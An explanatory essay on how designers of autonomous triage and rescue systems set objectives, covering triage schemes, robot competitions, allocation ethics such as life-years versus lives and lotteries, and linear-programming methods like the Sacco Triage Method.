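# Setting objectives for autonomous triage and rescue systems, and counting the harm of not acting

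## What triage and rescue systems decide

Triage means sorting casualties by priority when help cannot reach all of them in time. Ambulance crews do it after motorway pile-ups, military medics do it under fire, and nurses do a milder version every day in emergency departments. Machines now do parts of the work. Drones look for injured people, ground robots measure pulse and breathing from a few metres away, and software ranks the casualties it has data on. Whoever builds such a machine has to write down its objective, such as saving as many lives as possible. The wording affects who gets help and how heavily a death counts when the machine did not cause it but could have helped prevent it.

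### Sorting people quickly

Triage systems have to rank patients when resources are scarce. StatPearls (2024), a reference work for clinicians, gives the World Health Organization's definition of a mass casualty incident as an event whose patients, through their number, severity and variety, can rapidly overwhelm local medical resources. Once that happens, time spent on one patient is unavailable to others, and even "first come, first served" is a ranking. Moskop and Iserson (2007) write in *Triage in Medicine, Part II* that a doctor normally favours the patient at hand, whereas a triage officer has to assess everyone impartially and cannot promise full commitment to anyone. Many triage systems accept the death of a patient whom the staff could perhaps have saved, because the same hours and supplies will save several others.

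The most widely used scheme for such incidents in the United States is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment). Staff at a California hospital and fire department devised it in 1983 for rescuers with basic first-aid skills. The responder asks everyone who can walk to go to a set spot and gives them green tags. Anyone who does not breathe even after the responder opens the airway gets a black tag. Casualties get a red tag if they breathe more than 30 times a minute, have no pulse at the wrist, have slow blood return to the skin after pressure, or cannot follow a simple command. Everyone else gets a yellow tag.

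CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a US government guide, sorts casualties by colour. Red casualties need attention within minutes, or an hour at most, to survive. Yellow casualties have serious injuries but should remain stable for several hours, while green ones should remain stable for days. Black, also called "expectant", covers people unlikely to survive given their injuries, the level of available care, or both. A wound that would be tagged red when care is available can therefore be tagged black when care is scarce. The black tag also causes trouble in practice, because a passer-by may see a black-tagged person breathing. Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised* (2021) explains that a newer scheme, SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/transport), therefore keeps black for the dead and adds grey for people responders expect to die.

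Sorting casualties this quickly leads to both undertriage, which means ranking a casualty as less urgent than their condition warrants, and overtriage, which means ranking one as more urgent. For example, someone with a gunshot wound to the chest who can still walk gets a green tag under START, which is dangerous undertriage. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* notes that overtriage can overwhelm hospitals, that undertriage delays care for the sickest, and that both lead to deaths.

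Routine practice tolerates more overtriage than undertriage. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* gives the accepted limits as under 5% for undertriage and under 35% for overtriage. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, a systematic review, cites a 2015 study of 100 patients by Mary Colleen Bhalla and colleagues, in which START undertriaged 33% and overtriaged 12%. It correctly assigned only 13.8% of the patients who belonged in the red group. That is one small study, and StatPearls finds little data to favour any scheme over another, but a machine that faithfully copies the existing rules may also undertriage many patients.

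### Searching, classifying, treating, waiting

A machine may take part in four separate decisions: where to search, how to classify a casualty, whom to treat or move first, and when to call a human or wait for one. Classifying casualties does not settle the order of treatment. START triage assigns coloured tags regardless of how many victims or medics there are, so a lone responder with three red-tagged casualties still has to choose whom to treat first.

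Machines have their clearest advantage in search. RoboScout, the University of Maryland team that won the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge (a US defence research competition) in November 2026, sent drones over open ground and robot dogs into buildings. TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* reports that RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while two medics working without machines found about half. But the team controlled the robots manually for almost 40% of each run.

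Search errors are easy to overlook because a person nobody finds gets no triage tag. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Pennsylvania system that assigns a new sighting to a known casualty if the two positions are within two metres of each other. This rule stops one person from appearing on the map several times, but it could also record two people lying side by side as one.

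The system next classifies casualties. RoboScout's software takes readings from cameras, radar and microphones and puts a coloured pin on the medic's map. The team's leader, Derek Paley, said the software also infers conditions the sensors cannot observe directly, including triage status and evacuation priority (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*).

The reliability of such inferences depends heavily on the injury. Hughes and colleagues compared three image-reading methods on volunteers and manikins with simulated wounds. The best method for head injuries was right 83.5% of the time, but the best for severe bleeding was right only 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing whether bleeding was present or absent. A heart-rate network that the Pennsylvania team used in its first year tended to output 72 to 78 beats a minute whatever the true rate. Such a reading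 looks plausible and would hide a heart racing from blood loss. The team also had to choose which way the system should err. Its image model answers yes-or-no questions about two photographs of each casualty, and a single yes is enough to report an injury, which leans towards overtriage.

Humans still formally decide whom to treat. Tucker (2026) watched a RoboScout rehearsal in Virginia in which the machines had ten minutes on the scene before two medics went in. The medics stood at the edge with a tablet, read the pins and divided the first casualties between themselves. In Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026), medics also decide whom to treat or evacuate first, but the software first calculates an evacuation priority for each patient. A medic with two dozen casualties and little time will presumably start from the software's ranking,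 so a mistake in it can affect patients even though a human formally makes the decision.

Robots that move people are at an earlier stage. In the competition, ground robots had to stay at least two metres from casualties and drones at least six. *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield* (Newdick, 2026) reports footage of a heavy-lift drone pulling a wounded soldier out of a combat zone in Ukraine, which would be a world first. DARPA is still looking for robots that can drag casualties to safety, inject drugs and splint limbs, according to *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (Peck, 2026).

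The decision to call a human or wait for one gets the least attention, perhaps because it is often made as part of the engineering. The Pennsylvania robot starts measuring heart rate and breathing only when a user confirms that it is in the right place. It sends its findings when the radio link is strong and stores them when the link is weak. These are sensible choices, but either can leave a casualty waiting. Moskop and Iserson warn human triage officers that inaction is often the worst option, and the same holds for a robot that stands beside a bleeding person until an operator is free. Programming the robot to call for help with unusual cases only partly solves the problem, because it won't call if it fails to recognise that a case is unusual. Joshua Gaus, who works on RoboScout's drones, says in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that people recognise unusual cases well,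 while robots miss whatever was not in their training data.

Emergency dispatchers and hospitals make similar decisions away from disaster sites. Dispatch software typically proposes how urgent a call is and which vehicle to send, and a dispatcher can change the proposal. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale based on how sick a patient is and how many resources their care will probably need. A nurse normally assigns the level, and software can suggest one. In the rescue robots, language models are used for narrow tasks. One of RoboScout's robot dogs uses one to talk with casualties, and the Pennsylvania system uses one that processes both images and text to look for wounds. None of these tools makes the final decision on treatment, but each affects what information the person making it sees.

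### ATRACT, a drone for the battlefield medic

The British project ATRACT (A Trustworthy Robotic Autonomous system to support Casualty Triage) aimed to help medics who cannot easily move between casualties. Edge Hill University led it from April 2023 to April 2026, with the universities of Loughborough, Brighton and Portsmouth. The war in Ukraine prompted the project. Cheap shoulder-launched missiles have made helicopter evacuation far more dangerous there, so a frontline medic may have to handle several wounded soldiers in the first ten minutes without outside help.

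*ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a drone finds and films soldiers, and software cuts out a separate video clip of each one. A chest strap sends heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement by radio. One neural network condenses the video, another condenses the sensor readings, and a final layer combines the two to recognise what the person is doing. The system then presents the injury as low, mild or severe, and a human makes the final decision.

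The headline accuracy of 85.7% measures how well the system recognises acted movements, which is a different task from judging how urgently a wounded soldier needs help. The test subjects were healthy cadets acting out six movements: an arm injury, a head injury, limping, collapsing, crawling and running. Because the cadets' vital signs were normal, the researchers altered them with a model trained on intensive-care records, matching "arm injury" to bleeding patients and "collapse" to cardiac arrest. Nearly every accuracy figure in the paper is a whole number of sevenths (85.7% is six out of seven), which suggests a very small test set. The system made errors on the arm and head injuries but none on the other four movements. Ahmad and colleagues describe the system as limited for battlefield use at present.

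Lee, Kenning and colleagues state in *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist* that the project's system is "not fully autonomous" and that legal and ethical judgement rests with the human operator. Medics must be able to override the system, reject its information and repeat the assessment. Under the checklist, developers should also provide instructions that guard against relying on the system too much or too little. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue in a companion paper, *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, that trustworthiness comes from governance, documentation and oversight as well as from code.

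All this is reasonable, but a medic needs ATRACT most when the casualty is out of reach, and then the medic has little besides the drone's own video and readings to check its assessment against. The right to overrule the machine is therefore less useful than it would be at a bedside.

### Three casualties and one medic

A small invented case shows the effects of different aims. Casualties A, B and C need help from one medic, who has time to treat only two of them, one after the other. The table gives each casualty's chance of survival.

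| Casualty | Treated first | Treated second | Untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A is close to death and hard to save even with immediate care. B will probably die without treatment but probably live if treated soon. C is hurt but likely to recover without treatment.

To choose between plans, a system needs an objective function, which is the quantity it is built to maximize. One example is the expected number of survivors, which is the sum of the three people's chances of survival. For the plan "B then C", that is 0.90 for B, 0.90 for C and 0 for A, or 1.80.

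| Plan | Expected survivors |
|---|---|
| B then C | 1.80 |
| B then A | 1.70 |
| A then B | 1.60 |
| C then B | 1.55 |
| A then C | 1.40 |
| C then A | 1.25 |

The best plan leaves A to die. Treating the sickest first, A then B, results in 0.20 more expected deaths than the best plan, or one extra death in every five such incidents. A's chance of survival rises by 0.30, but B's falls by 0.30 because B has to wait, and C's falls by 0.20 because C gets no treatment.

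Following colour tags does not produce the best plan either. Suppose A and B both show red signs and C is yellow. A medic who follows the colours strictly treats both reds and ends up with 1.60 or 1.70, depending on which comes first. To reach 1.80, the medic must pass over a red casualty for a yellow one, unless someone has already judged A expectant.

A constraint is a condition that every permitted plan must meet, no matter how much good breaking it would do. If the sickest person must always go first, only the two plans beginning with A remain, and the best available total falls to 1.60. A proxy measure is something measurable that stands in for the outcome the designer wants. Survival may take weeks to establish, so a designer might instead count how many red-tagged casualties the system treats. Treating A then B would score two and treating B then C would score one, so the system would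 learn to prefer the worse plan.

Whether a system's choice harms someone depends on the baseline, which is the action or policy with which that choice is compared. A harm of omission occurs when a person ends up worse off than under the baseline because the system did not act, acted late or left something out. If the baseline is to treat patient B and then patient C, and the system recommends treating patient A and then B, B suffers a harm of omission through delay and C through neglect. If the baseline is that nobody gets any treatment, the same recommendation harms no one.

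A harm of commission occurs when something the system does leaves a person worse off than under the baseline. According to TecnoAndroid, Jeremy Pamplin, who ran the competition for DARPA, warned of such harm when he said that moving a casualty without knowing exactly what is wrong can injure or kill. A, B and C suffer no harm of commission as long as the treatment itself is safe. But if the baseline for each of them is to be treated first, all six plans contain a harm of omission, because someone always goes untreated. The loss from going untreated is 0.30 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.25 for C.

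## Choosing what counts as a good outcome

"B then C" came out best in the three-casualty case because the sum counted each survivor as one, no matter how long or how well they would live afterwards. A designer could count something else, and medicine offers no neutral way to choose. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, reject the common idea that "medical need" can settle who gets a scarce treatment. Even when a patient's prognosis is known, someone has to decide how much it should matter.

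Persad and colleagues survey eight principles. Lotteries and first-come, first-served are meant to treat people equally. Sickest-first and youngest-first favour the worst off. Two others maximise the number of lives saved or the years of life saved. The last two reward usefulness, either expected (a worker who makes vaccines) or past (someone who once donated an organ). Persad and colleagues think that no principle is enough alone, and they exclude sickest-first and first-come, first-served from any mixture because both make the choice depend on irrelevant facts. First-come, first-served, for example, favours people with money, information and transport.

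### Lives, years, need and usefulness

Saving the most lives seems to be the objective that needs the least justification, and it spares the designer from comparing one person's life with another's. But it ignores things that many people care about. Persad and colleagues ask whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would live ten years each. Saving the three saves more lives, but saving the 20-year-old saves more years of life, 60 rather than 30.

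A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, multiplies each year of life by a score for the person's health. One British measure scores moderate mobility impairment at 0.85, so ten years with it count as 8.5 QALYs. Persad and colleagues object that a QALY total doesn't show how the benefits are distributed. Curing a few people of appendicitis and capping the teeth of many could produce the same number of QALYs.

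Priority for the worst off is an ambiguous principle. If it means treating the person who is sickest now, A comes first. Persad and colleagues object that when help is truly scarce, how ill someone is at this moment is an arbitrary fact. A person who is getting worse may soon be just as badly off, and treating the sickest first assumes there will be time for the other one later. B, for example, is getting worse while the medic works on A.

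Moskop and Iserson find a similar ambiguity in attempts to apply the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which a society should arrange its institutions to benefit its least advantaged members most. One interpreter, Winslow, treats death as the worst outcome and concludes that triage should minimise deaths. But the worst-off people at a disaster are arguably those most likely to die, and putting them first would increase deaths. A system that maximised the lowest of the three survival chances would choose A then B, because every other plan leaves someone with a chance of 0.20 or less.

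Armies give the most weight to a patient's usefulness. Some military triage systems treat the lightly wounded first so that they can return to combat, and in the 1940s an American committee gave penicillin to soldiers before civilians, partly according to how soon they could return to duty. Treating health workers early has a more medical purpose, since they can then treat others. Suppose C is a medic. Treating C before B lowers the expected number of survivors among the three casualties by 0.25, so C's earlier return to work would have to save at least 0.25 expected lives elsewhere. Persad and colleagues accept such priority in some public health emergencies, for people who really are indispensable. They are warier of judging social worth in general, as a Seattle committee did when it rationed dialysis in the 1960s. Critics attacked that committee's preference for parents and churchgoers.

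Persad and colleagues recommend the complete lives system, which combines priority for the young with prognosis, the number of lives saved and lotteries. In emergencies, it also considers how useful a person is to others. People aged roughly 15 to 40 get the best chance. Adolescents rank above infants because others have already invested in them and they have begun plans of their own. Persad and colleagues stress that the system is a framework, "not an algorithm". This is a problem for a programmer, because a young patient with a poor prognosis gains priority for youth and loses it for prognosis, and the system doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

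Emanuel's later guidance for the Covid-19 pandemic, written with other colleagues, leaves a similar gap. According to *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the guidance took "maximising benefits" to mean saving more lives and more years of life. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide for neurosurgeons, points out that someone still has to choose between these two aims.

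### What life-years do to A, B and C

Suppose A would live another 50 years if saved, B another 10 and C another 30. Expected life-years are the sum of each person's chance of survival times those years. Treating A and then C gives 0.30 × 50 for A, 0.90 × 30 for C and 0.20 × 10 for the untreated B, or 15 + 27 + 2 = 44.

| Plan | Expected survivors | Expected life-years | Expected weighted years if C is blind |
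|---|---|---|---|
| B then C | 1.80 | 36.0 | 25.2 |
| B then A | 1.70 | 35.0 | 26.6 |
| A then B | 1.60 | 42.0 | 33.6 |
| C then B | 1.55 | 34.5 | 23.1 |
| A then C | 1.40 | 44.0 | 33.2 |
| C then A | 1.25 | 35.5 | 24.1 |

A then C gives the most expected life-years but the second-fewest expected survivors. Compared with B then C, it gains eight expected life-years and loses 0.40 expected survivors, because A's chance of survival rises from zero to 0.30 while B's falls from 0.90 to 0.20. C's chance is the same under both plans.

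The last column adds a weight for disability, as in the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which the World Health Organization has endorsed. In the version that Persad and colleagues discuss, a year lived with blindness counts as roughly 0.6 of a healthy year. If C is blind, C's 30 remaining years count as 18, and treating A then B narrowly becomes the best plan. C's injuries, remaining years, and chances with and without treatment are unchanged, but C now goes untreated because of the blindness and has a survival chance of 0.70 instead of 0.90.

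### Objections from age and disability

The philosopher John Harris rejects weights of this kind. As Savulescu (2025) explains in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Harris thinks a life has value because the person living it values it. Someone with ten years left may want them as much as someone else wants fifty, so the length and quality of a life give no reason to rank people who all want to go on living. Harris concludes that QALYs discriminate against old people, disabled people and people with rare diseases that cost a lot to treat.

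Even writers who reject much of Harris's position accept a good deal of what he says about disability. Persad and colleagues observe that someone used to a wheelchair might reasonably value another year as much as anyone else. Savulescu finds a strong case for giving equal consideration to people who are blind, deaf or paralysed, since they report equal happiness once they have adapted. But he thinks nobody could reasonably give a permanently unconscious person an equal claim to an organ transplant, so he keeps quality of life as a factor in extreme cases. A rescue system will seldom be able to identify such cases at the scene, so a designer probably loses little by giving every survivor the same weight for quality of life.

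Age is a harder case. Persad and colleagues deny that favouring the young resembles favouring a race or a sex, because everyone who is now 65 was once 25. A rule that favours people at 25 can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives. This defence doesn't extend to disabilities such as blindness, which most people never experience.

Harris himself limits equal claims to people who have not yet had a "fair innings", a reasonable span of life, which he put at 70 years and Savulescu suggests might now be 80 or 85. Suppose A is 30, B is 70 and C is 50. With the threshold at 70, B has had a fair innings, so A and C have equal priority over B. With the threshold at 80, all three have equal claims. Savulescu doubts that a threshold is the right approach. He argues that people who did not know whether they would be the 20-year-old or the 60-year-old would want the 20-year-old saved, because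 more years are at stake. The dispute continued during the pandemic, when *Combatting Covid-19* called a vaccine proposal by Emanuel and others, which stressed premature deaths, "gratuitously and unethically selective".

A triage program with no age field could still take age into account through a frailty score, even where the law forbids using age directly. Savulescu describes a similar shift during the pandemic, when British doctors who were wary of using age turned to "frailty" instead. In practice, frailty stood in for a patient's chance of survival, how long they would survive and their quality of life afterwards.

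### Whether the numbers should decide

Even if no person's life outweighs another's, two lives might outweigh one. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that they do not. He imagines having a limited supply of a drug that six dying people need. One of them, David, needs all of it to survive, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people think that, special circumstances aside, he must save the five, but Taurek disagrees.

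In one argument, Taurek says that if David owned the drug, he would do nothing wrong by taking it. Taurek then assumes that whatever David may do for himself, another person may do for him, unless that person owes something to the others. It follows that nobody has a duty to save the five. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejects the assumption because David may put himself first only when the life at stake is his own, and a bystander has no such excuse. Without that distinction, a rescuer would be free to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepts this consequence, but few others would.

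Taurek also argues that harms to different people cannot be added together. When told that five deaths are worse than one, he asks for whom they are worse, since each of the five people loses only one life. He writes that many mild headaches do not add up to anyone's having a migraine. Parfit replies that nobody claims they do, only that many small pains can together be as bad as a large one. Most people accept that fifty headaches in one person's life are more suffering than one headache, and Parfit sees no reason why fifty headaches should not also be more suffering when fifty people have one each.

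Taurek and Parfit both appeal to equality. Taurek would toss a coin even to choose between saving one person and saving fifty, so that everyone has the same chance. Parfit concludes that equality favors saving the larger group, and ends his paper: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to defend saving the many without adding up losses. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, illustrates their reasoning with a rescuer who can save either Alan or Bob. Either choice is permissible. But if the rescuer can save Christine along with Bob, Kamm and Scanlon argue that permitting either choice would be unfair to her, because her presence would make no difference. Alan's and Bob's claims balance each other, so hers must break the tie. Doggett answers that Christine makes a difference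 even if either choice is permissible, as Taurek holds, because a rescuer who saves Bob must now save her too. Doggett adds that insisting she must also determine which group is saved assumes the conclusion.

Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, clarifies the gap by comparing the two positions to voting rules. Majority rule and unanimity rule both ignore who casts which vote, so they treat voters as equals. But one extra vote breaks a tie under majority rule, while it may not under unanimity rule. Kamm and Scanlon need this tie-breaking property, which does not follow from treating people equally.

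Kamm also argues that saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Alan, because it is better than saving Bob alone, and saving Bob alone is exactly as good as saving Alan. Muñoz thinks Taurek can reject the claim that saving Bob is exactly as good as saving Alan, since two people's lives may matter equally without being interchangeable the way two banknotes are. Muñoz still finds Taurek's view close to incredible, and suspects that no argument from neutral premises will settle the question. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that the treatment of aggregation seemed to him the least satisfactory part of his book.

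This dispute matters less for a public rescue service, because Taurek accepts counting the number of people saved there, though on different grounds. He imagines a Coast Guard captain who can sail to the many people at the north end of a volcanic island or the few at the south. The ship belongs to all of them, and if nobody knew in advance which end they would be at, everyone could agree to a policy of saving the larger group because it gives each person the best chance of being saved. The same reasoning applies to triage. Someone equally likely to become A, B or C has a 0.60 chance of survival if the policy is B then C, and about 0.53 if it is A then B.

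The agreement depends on people not knowing where they will be. Those who live at the south end know the ship will always go north first, and Taurek thinks they could reasonably refuse to pay an equal share for it. This may be the paper's most useful point for a designer. People in a remote valley, or people with an illness that would usually put them in A's position, can foresee that a system built to save the most lives will tend to pass them over, so they have a complaint that the average citizen lacks.

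### Drawing lots

A lottery gives everyone who needs rescue a chance of it. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that a rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. His wider theory, as Sharadin (2016) describes it in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When the good is indivisible, a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim serves as a substitute. Fairness in this sense is only about how people are treated relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that it is perfectly achieved even if all the candidates get nothing, so the reason for rescuing anyone must be something other than fairness.

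Other defenders of lotteries would weight the odds by group size. The rescuer draws one of the six names at random, then saves that person and everyone who can be saved along with them. David has a one in six chance of being saved, and each of the others has a five in six chance. This proportional lottery saves 4.33 people on average, compared with three for a coin toss and five for always saving the larger group.

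Scanlon objects that once the rescuer has given every claim its full weight, there is no reason to hold a proportional lottery. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, argues that this objection does not show the lottery to be unfair. Adams, in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, argues that the most plausible version of the lottery fails to give each person equal respect. Parfit grants that there is some case for tossing a coin, but thinks that the lives lost outweigh it. The person who needs the whole drug is unlucky, and a coin toss only moves the bad luck to someone else.

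The three-casualty case is more complicated than these examples. Each casualty belongs to more than one pair that the medic could treat, and Taurek concedes in a footnote that it is not obvious how his view handles such overlapping groups. A lottery could give A, B and C the same chance of treatment but not the same chance of survival, since A's never exceeds 0.30 and C's never falls below 0.70. If the medic picks one of the six plans at random, A survives with a chance of about 0.13, B with 0.57 and C with 0.85. The expected number of survivors is then 1.55, which is 0.25 fewer than under the best plan and a large loss for the sake of giving A a small chance.

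### The unit, the time horizon and ties

The designer must first specify the unit of benefit, such as "expected survivors, each counting as one", because "maximise benefit" alone leaves it undefined. If remaining years of life, health, age or military rank change a person's weight, the specification should give the weights as numbers so that people can see how the system would treat someone like the blind C.

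The time horizon can change the answer as much as the unit does. Suppose a system counts life-years but stops counting ten years after the rescue. A, B and C would then each count for ten years, and counting life-years would give the same ranking of plans as counting lives. The plan B then C stays ahead until the cap reaches about 23 years, when A then C overtakes it. A designer may choose a cap only because long forecasts are unreliable, but the cap would also determine how much age matters.

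Setting a horizon also means deciding which patients count. Moskop and Iserson point out that anyone who judges triage by its consequences has to include foreseeable future patients as well as those present. In Savulescu's ventilator example, if one group of patients needs ventilators for six weeks and another for two, treating the second group saves three times as many people, other things being equal. In the three-casualty case, giving the second slot to C raises C's chance by 0.20. If there is an even chance that a new casualty will arrive in time and gain 0.60 from that slot, holding it open has an expected gain of 0.30, but a system that counts only casualties already identified will never hold it open.

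Designers need to set a rule for ties. Otherwise, a program that takes the highest score may settle an exact tie by the order of its list, which could mean an accidental first-come, first-served rule favoring whichever casualty the drone filmed first. Persad and colleagues suggest lotteries between roughly equal candidates, so that small differences do not decide who lives. The designer then has to define "roughly equal". If plans within 0.10 expected survivors of the best count as tied, the medic tosses a coin between B then C and B then A. This lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.05. A gets a 0.05 chance of survival, and C's chance falls from 0.90 to 0.80.

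The rule should also specify what may break a tie. *How to count sore throats* considers a choice between saving one person and saving another while also curing a sore throat. It defends tossing a coin, because letting the sore throat decide would take away someone's even chance of living for the sake of something trivial. The same objection would apply to a robot that chose between two equally urgent casualties by which rescue would use less battery power, unless the saved power could help to save someone else.

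## Writing "save the most lives" as an optimisation problem

A designer who has decided to count survivors, each as one, must then express that aim in a form a computer can calculate. This requires a survival function for each casualty, which gives the person's chance of survival depending on when help arrives, and a limit on how many casualties the medics or vehicles can handle in each period. In the three-casualty case, each row of survival chances is a survival function, and the limit is one casualty per slot.

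Let Sᵢ(t) be casualty i's chance of survival with treatment in slot t, and Uᵢ the chance without any treatment. Let xᵢₜ equal 1 if casualty i gets slot t and 0 if not. The best plan is the set of values for xᵢₜ that maximises

Σᵢ Σₜ xᵢₜ Sᵢ(t) + Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ xᵢₜ) Uᵢ

The first part adds up the chances of everyone who gets treatment, and the second part adds up the chances of everyone else. No slot may hold more casualties than its capacity, and nobody may take more than one slot. For B then C, the sum is 1.80, as before.

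A computer can check all six plans for three casualties. Twenty casualties and twenty slots allow more than two million million million orders, but every term in the sum and in the limits is a decision multiplied by a fixed number. This makes the problem a linear programme, and standard software solves even large ones quickly without checking every order.

Leaving untreated casualties out of the sum can change which plan scores best. Suppose C's chance without treatment were 0.85 instead of 0.70. B then A would give 1.85 expected survivors and B then C only 1.80, because the second slot now adds 0.10 to A's chance and 0.05 to C's. A sum over treated casualties alone would score B then A at 1.00 and B then C at 1.80, so the system would give the second slot to C, who benefits less from it than A.

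Real survival functions cover many more than two points in time. *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management* (2026) gives each simulated patient an S-shaped curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + exp(at − b)), where t is the time elapsed, a sets how steeply the curve falls, and b/a is the time at which the chance of survival is 50%. With a = 0.1 per minute and b = 3, the chance is 95% at the start, 50% after half an hour and 5% after an hour. The software directing the drones does not have access to a and b. It works from each patient's current triage weight and a timer, as a real system would have to, so it cannot predict which of two patients with the same weight will soon get worse.

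### The Sacco Triage Method

The best-known attempt to run triage as a linear programme is the Sacco Triage Method, which its developers conceived shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Navin, Sacco and McGill (2009) set out a version for people of military age in *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims*.

The method starts with a score from 0 to 12. The responder gives 0 to 4 points each for breathing rate, pulse and best response to a command or to pain. Someone who breathes 30 times a minute (3 points), has a pulse of 130 (3 points) and only pulls away from a painful stimulus (2 points) scores 8.

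A formula then converts the score into a chance of survival. Navin and colleagues fitted it to records of 99,369 patients from Pennsylvania's trauma centres. For gunshot wounds assessed at the scene, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(4.70 − 0.70 × score)), which gives about 0.71 for a score of 8, 0.54 for 7 and 0.13 for 4. To test such formulas, they took a held-back set of patients and compared every survivor with every patient who died. Using assessments made at the scene, the formulas gave the survivor the higher chance in 91% to 94% of pairs, depending on the type of injury, with ties counting as half.

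The next step is to estimate how fast people get worse while they wait. No suitable data existed, so the researchers asked 11 trauma experts how each score would change every half hour for six hours with only minimal care. The experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, then answered again. The researchers took the medians. For penetrating wounds such as gunshots, a casualty with a score of 8 stays at 8 for the first hour, but one with a score of 7 drops to 5 within half an hour, and the chance of survival falls from 0.54 to 0.23.

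Finally, the linear programme calculates how many casualties with each score to move in each half hour. It maximises the expected number of survivors, given the number of people at each score and the transport available. The software takes seconds and can run again when another ambulance arrives.

Navin and colleagues also worked out fixed rules for medics without a computer, ranking scores by how much the chance of survival would fall in the coming period. If a gunshot casualty waits through the first half hour, that chance falls by about 0.31 with a score of 7, by about 0.16 with a score of 5, and not at all with a score of 8. The casualty with a 7 therefore goes ahead of both the sicker and the healthier one. The order changes over time. When the journey to full care takes 90 minutes, casualties with scores of 7, 6 and 5 go first at the start, but by the third half hour those with scores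 of 8 and 9 go ahead of them, because the lower-scoring casualties are by then unlikely to survive the trip.

The researchers compared the method with START in 18 simulated incidents of 60 casualties each. The table gives the expected number of survivors for penetrating wounds at the scene when half the casualties score 2 to 4 and half score 6 to 8. START's result is a range because START does not rank casualties within a colour.

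| Casualties moved per half hour | Sacco method | START |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.97 | 10.50 to 12.17 |
| 10 | 13.89 | 5.23 to 7.89 |
| 6 | 11.20 | 0.75 to 4.28 |

With unlimited transport, 18.55 would survive. Over all 18 simulations, the gain ran from about 20% to a factor of more than 18, and it was largest where transport was scarcest. (The article's text puts the largest gains down to the mix of injuries, but its own figures for unlimited transport show that the results are grouped by transport level.)

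These gains probably overstate the method's advantage. The simulations assume that START tags scores of 2 to 4 red and scores of 6 to 8 yellow, so following START means spending hours moving people who are almost certain to die while the others deteriorate. But a casualty who scores 8 or less usually cannot obey a command or is breathing very fast, and under START's actual rules either is enough for a red tag. Nearly all 60 casualties would therefore be tagged red and moved in no particular order, which is a poor policy but better than consistently taking the worst cases first.

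The inputs are also uncertain, because the survival estimates come from patients treated at trauma centres in normal times and the rates of deterioration are expert opinion. Errors in either could put the wrong person first. The score may also be no better than START at predicting death. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a systematic review and guideline, gives the Sacco score 0.82 on the same pairwise measure of accuracy, and START 0.846 in a study of 530,695 trauma patients. Neither figure comes from a mass casualty incident. If the score is no better than START at predicting death, most of the method's advantage must come from accounting for time and transport.

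Critics also often call the method impractical, because it replaces four colours with 13 scores and needs a computer for its best results. The scoring itself seems manageable. In an exercise that Navin's team ran, responders scored 91.7% of casualties correctly with the Sacco method and 71.0% with START, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*. They still preferred START, which they wrongly believed was faster and more accurate. American military medicine has since chosen a simpler approach. *Triage in Action* describes a two-pass, principles-based model that became part of the 2025 guidelines for combat casualty care.

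### When the most urgent patient should wait

Scheduling researchers had studied a similar problem for decades, in which jobs expire if nobody starts them in time. Argon, Ziya and Righter (2007), in *Scheduling Impatient Jobs in a Clearing System*, applied it to triage. In their model, one medical team faces a fixed group of patients, each of whom dies if treatment does not begin in time. The team cannot interrupt a treatment, and aims to start treating as many patients as possible before they die.

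They proved that if the patient likely to die soonest also needs the shortest treatment, that patient should be treated first, however many others are waiting. But the most urgent patients often need the longest treatment, and then the best order depends on how many patients are waiting.

Suppose urgent patients survive an hour on average without treatment and need 30 minutes each, while less urgent ones survive four hours on average and need ten minutes. One rule that Argon and colleagues propose compares the expected deaths among waiting patients during each possible treatment. With one patient of each kind, treating the urgent one leaves the other waiting half an hour, for about 0.13 expected deaths. Treating the less urgent one leaves the urgent one waiting ten minutes, for about 0.17, so the urgent patient goes first. With five of each, treating an urgent patient means about 2.6 expected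 deaths among the nine still waiting, compared with about 1.0 for treating a less urgent one, so a less urgent patient goes first. Adding just one patient of either kind to the original pair is enough to reverse the order.

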